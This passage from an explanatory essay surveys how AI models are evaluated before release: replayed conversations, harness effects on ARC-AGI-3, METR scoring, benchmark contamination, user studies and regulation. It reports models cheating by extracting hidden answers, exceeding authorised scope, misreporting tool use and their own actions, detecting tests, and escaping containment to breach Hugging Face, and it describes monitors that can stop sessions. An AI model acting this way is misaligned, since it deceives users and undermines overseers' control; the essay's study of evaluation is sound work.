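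Mukundan and colleagues still think testing can support narrower claims. For a bounded workflow, it may be justified to specify a distribution. For other uses, they want developers to state which tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions their evidence covers. Evidence for an output may also not support the decision based on it. If a hiring model accurately predicts how long employees stay, an employer may take a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence and reject the applicant, even though the model's accuracy supports only the forecast.

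### Replaying old conversations

A company with millions of users has a sample of how people use its models, although it comes from the past. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a sample predicts the behaviour of OpenAI's next model.

1. They drew recent ChatGPT conversations at random and cut each one off after a message from the user.
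2. The unreleased model wrote the next reply, which no user saw.
3. Another model, with fixed instructions, checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool.
4. The share of bad replies served as a forecast. After release, the team measured the same behaviours in real conversations.

Simulating deployment is close to a silent trial, except that the conversations come from an archive. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast of how common a behaviour would be was off by a factor of 1.5. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time.

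The method did less well against a simple baseline that assumes each rate will stay as it was under the previous model. In a preregistered comparison for GPT-5.4, the replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). It helped mainly with behaviours whose rates changed, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which those will be. The worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2.

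To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, so any remaining gap had to come from the test setup. Most of the largest errors came from the setup. The team suspects that its software for generating replies differed from the live product's. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The kidney network in Toronto failed for a similar reason, when the image format changed.

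This weakens Mukundan and colleagues' objection for a chatbot that replaces a similar chatbot, because the change in what users asked added little error. It doesn't help with new abilities, since old conversations contain few requests for things the old model couldn't do. The sample also left out business accounts, the coding product, conversations with attached files and the programming interface through which other companies use the model. It can't measure rare events either, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

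Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records. When the team used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. The public data is still useful for spotting large differences.

### One model, two scores

A score for a general-purpose model also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to a task and controls what it can remember between steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results under two harnesses.

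| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with its maker's own tools. A company that plans to run the model in its own software may get results that differ from both.

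TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that much of the press, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large gain. But harness settings had already made a big difference for the older model, as the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows.

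The scoring rule can matter just as much. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's software tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
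|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. Epic and the Michigan researchers had a similar dispute about what counted as sepsis. Here, a reader needs to know whether the question is what the model can achieve by any means or what it can achieve within the rules. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

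Two safety tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. When OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went beyond the target it was authorised to work on in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The scenarios differed, so both results may be correct, and any claim that a model "stays within scope" should name the test used.

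### Answers in the training data

A hospital can use patient numbers to check whether anyone appears in both its training and test sets. Developers who train on much of the public internet have a harder time checking for overlap, because many copies of the test questions and answers may be online.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model gets the code and a description of a fault, and passes if its repair satisfies tests it can't see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the problems. For some, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter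 that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning drew on knowledge of the project's release notes.

Engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests rejected correct repairs that didn't use a particular function name. A model that solved every problem except the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best reported score was 80.9%, which left little room to measure real improvement. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro.

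It later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, which is possible because some tests are so weak that an incomplete repair passes.

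Private tasks reduce the problem, and the organisers of the brain-tumour challenge kept some scans back for the same reason. Tasks written after a model's training ended would work like a temporal split. Even if a test has never leaked, a model may recognise that it is being tested and may then behave differently. GPT-5.2 classified almost all transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of both real and replayed conversations.

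### Good answers and worse diagnoses

Exam questions usually contain the facts needed to answer them, but a patient may leave out the important symptom, so the model has to ask for it. Mukundan and colleagues discuss a randomised study by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios, some with a language model and some with their usual resources. The models did well when tested alone, but people using them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than the control group and did not differ significantly from it in choosing what to do next. Users gave incomplete information, the models misinterpreted some of it, and users didn't always follow good advice.

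Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in schools. In their study of nearly a thousand high-school students, those who practised mathematics with a general GPT-4 chatbot did better than the control group during practice but worse once they lost access to it. A version with tutoring safeguards largely avoided the harm, so the result depended on the model's setup as well as the model itself.

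Checking the output alone can miss other failures. C. Y. K. Williams and colleagues (2025), a different group from the OpenAI team, found invented content in 42% of GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits and clinically relevant omissions in 47%, although the average potential harm was low.

Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, so the GPT-4 figures shouldn't be used to judge current performance. Answering a complete question is still different from helping someone with an incomplete one, and a hospital or school can measure that difference only by testing with its own users.

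An organisation with one defined use for a model is better placed to test it than the developer, because it can check the model for that use, as a hospital can with a diagnostic model. Nubank, a digital bank, tests changes to its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 simulations takes under ten minutes, and that the simulations caught agents failing to call the bank's software tools correctly. But the bank replaces any tool that would change real records with an imitation, so the simulations don't test delays, stored data or side effects. It therefore evaluates the changes with real customers afterwards and uses those results to decide whether to deploy them.

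### Trying the model inside the company

Developers can also let their own staff use a model before the public does. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this with a model built to work on its own for long periods. In monitored use by a limited group, the model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can stop a session. It then restored limited access.

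OpenAI's internal use of the model, like the first silent trial in Toronto, revealed a problem that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replay probably overstates how well the safeguards work in new situations, because OpenAI designed them in response to those failures. The Toronto team needed a second set of scans for the same reason. OpenAI also reports several weeks of renewed use without a serious circumvention, which is better evidence, but the period is short and no outsider has checked the result.

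An AI agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, can do damage during testing, unlike a model in a silent trial. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that in the summer of 2026 two OpenAI models escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

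Imitated tools avoid some of this danger. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate real tools' replies to a coding agent. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past replies and read-only access to network services. A third model, asked to tell the real session from the imitated one, chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. When the second model had none of these aids, the third chose wrongly 11.6% of the time.

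Employees of an AI company are also unusual users. They write a lot of code and know how models fail, so their use is weak evidence of how a worried patient will phrase a question. Staged release partly addresses this by adding outside users in steps. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first, and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users and other companies over the following days. A few days with many users can expose a common fault but can't show whether students learn less or patients seek help too late, and by then the model is already in use.

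Bad results in internal tests can lead a developer to stop a release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October 2026. In some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. The Free Press Journal adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the press reports don't name. Outsiders can't tell how close the model came to passing, or whether OpenAI had fixed the pass mark beforehand, as a good silent trial requires.

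### Does broader training solve the problem?

Many of the failures in medicine came from models trained on data from a few hospitals. A model trained on a large part of what people have written may meet far fewer situations that are truly new to it, and there is substantial evidence for this. GPT-6 Astra had to learn the rules of unfamiliar games, and in the Provider Adapter harness it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. D'Amour and colleagues tested two image classifiers, and the one pretrained on more data did far better on every stress test. In the replay experiment, changes in users' requests added little error.

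This is a good reason to expect fewer failures from unfamiliar inputs, but it has limits. ARC Prize points out that its games, unlike most work, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. D'Amour and colleagues also found that large pretrained models can be underspecified.

Broad training also can't supply facts that exist only at the site. A model may have been trained on every published definition of sepsis and still have no information about which one a hospital's records use. The hospital can add that to the model's instructions, but the instructions then become part of the system that needs testing. To settle how much scale helps, researchers would need to compare smaller and larger general models at the same real workplaces, with the same users and outcomes. The game scores and replayed chats fall far short of that comparison.

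### What the law asks of developers

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products that companies build with them. Developers must document their testing and its results, and tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which include the most capable ones, must also run state-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The Act doesn't require tests in a representative set of workplaces. A voluntary code of practice comes closer by asking for evaluations with external validity, meaning that their results hold outside the test environment.

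When a company turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk product, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act's separate rules on representative data and accuracy apply to that product. Mukundan and colleagues note that those rules also cover assumptions about what the data measure. This is directly relevant to an employer who treats a forecast of how long someone will stay in a job as a measure of character.

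American state laws focus on catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess these risks, including those from using a model internally. When they release a new model, they have to summarise the assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets similar duties. Neither law covers a model that gives poor advice in one clinic, though a company that sells it as a medical device still has to meet FDA requirements.

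The framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers ordinary failures more directly, but it is voluntary. It calls for organisations to demonstrate validity before deployment, and its accompanying playbook recommends that they plan for use outside the conditions they tested.

Mukundan and colleagues propose making such advice an obligation. For each important claim about a person, an institution would have to present the evidence, state the permitted use, list the changes that require a new test, and name someone who can suspend the system. The developer would supply evidence about the model's abilities and known limits, and the institution would have to justify relying on the model locally. The proposal is untested, and they warn that a completed template would prove nothing by itself.
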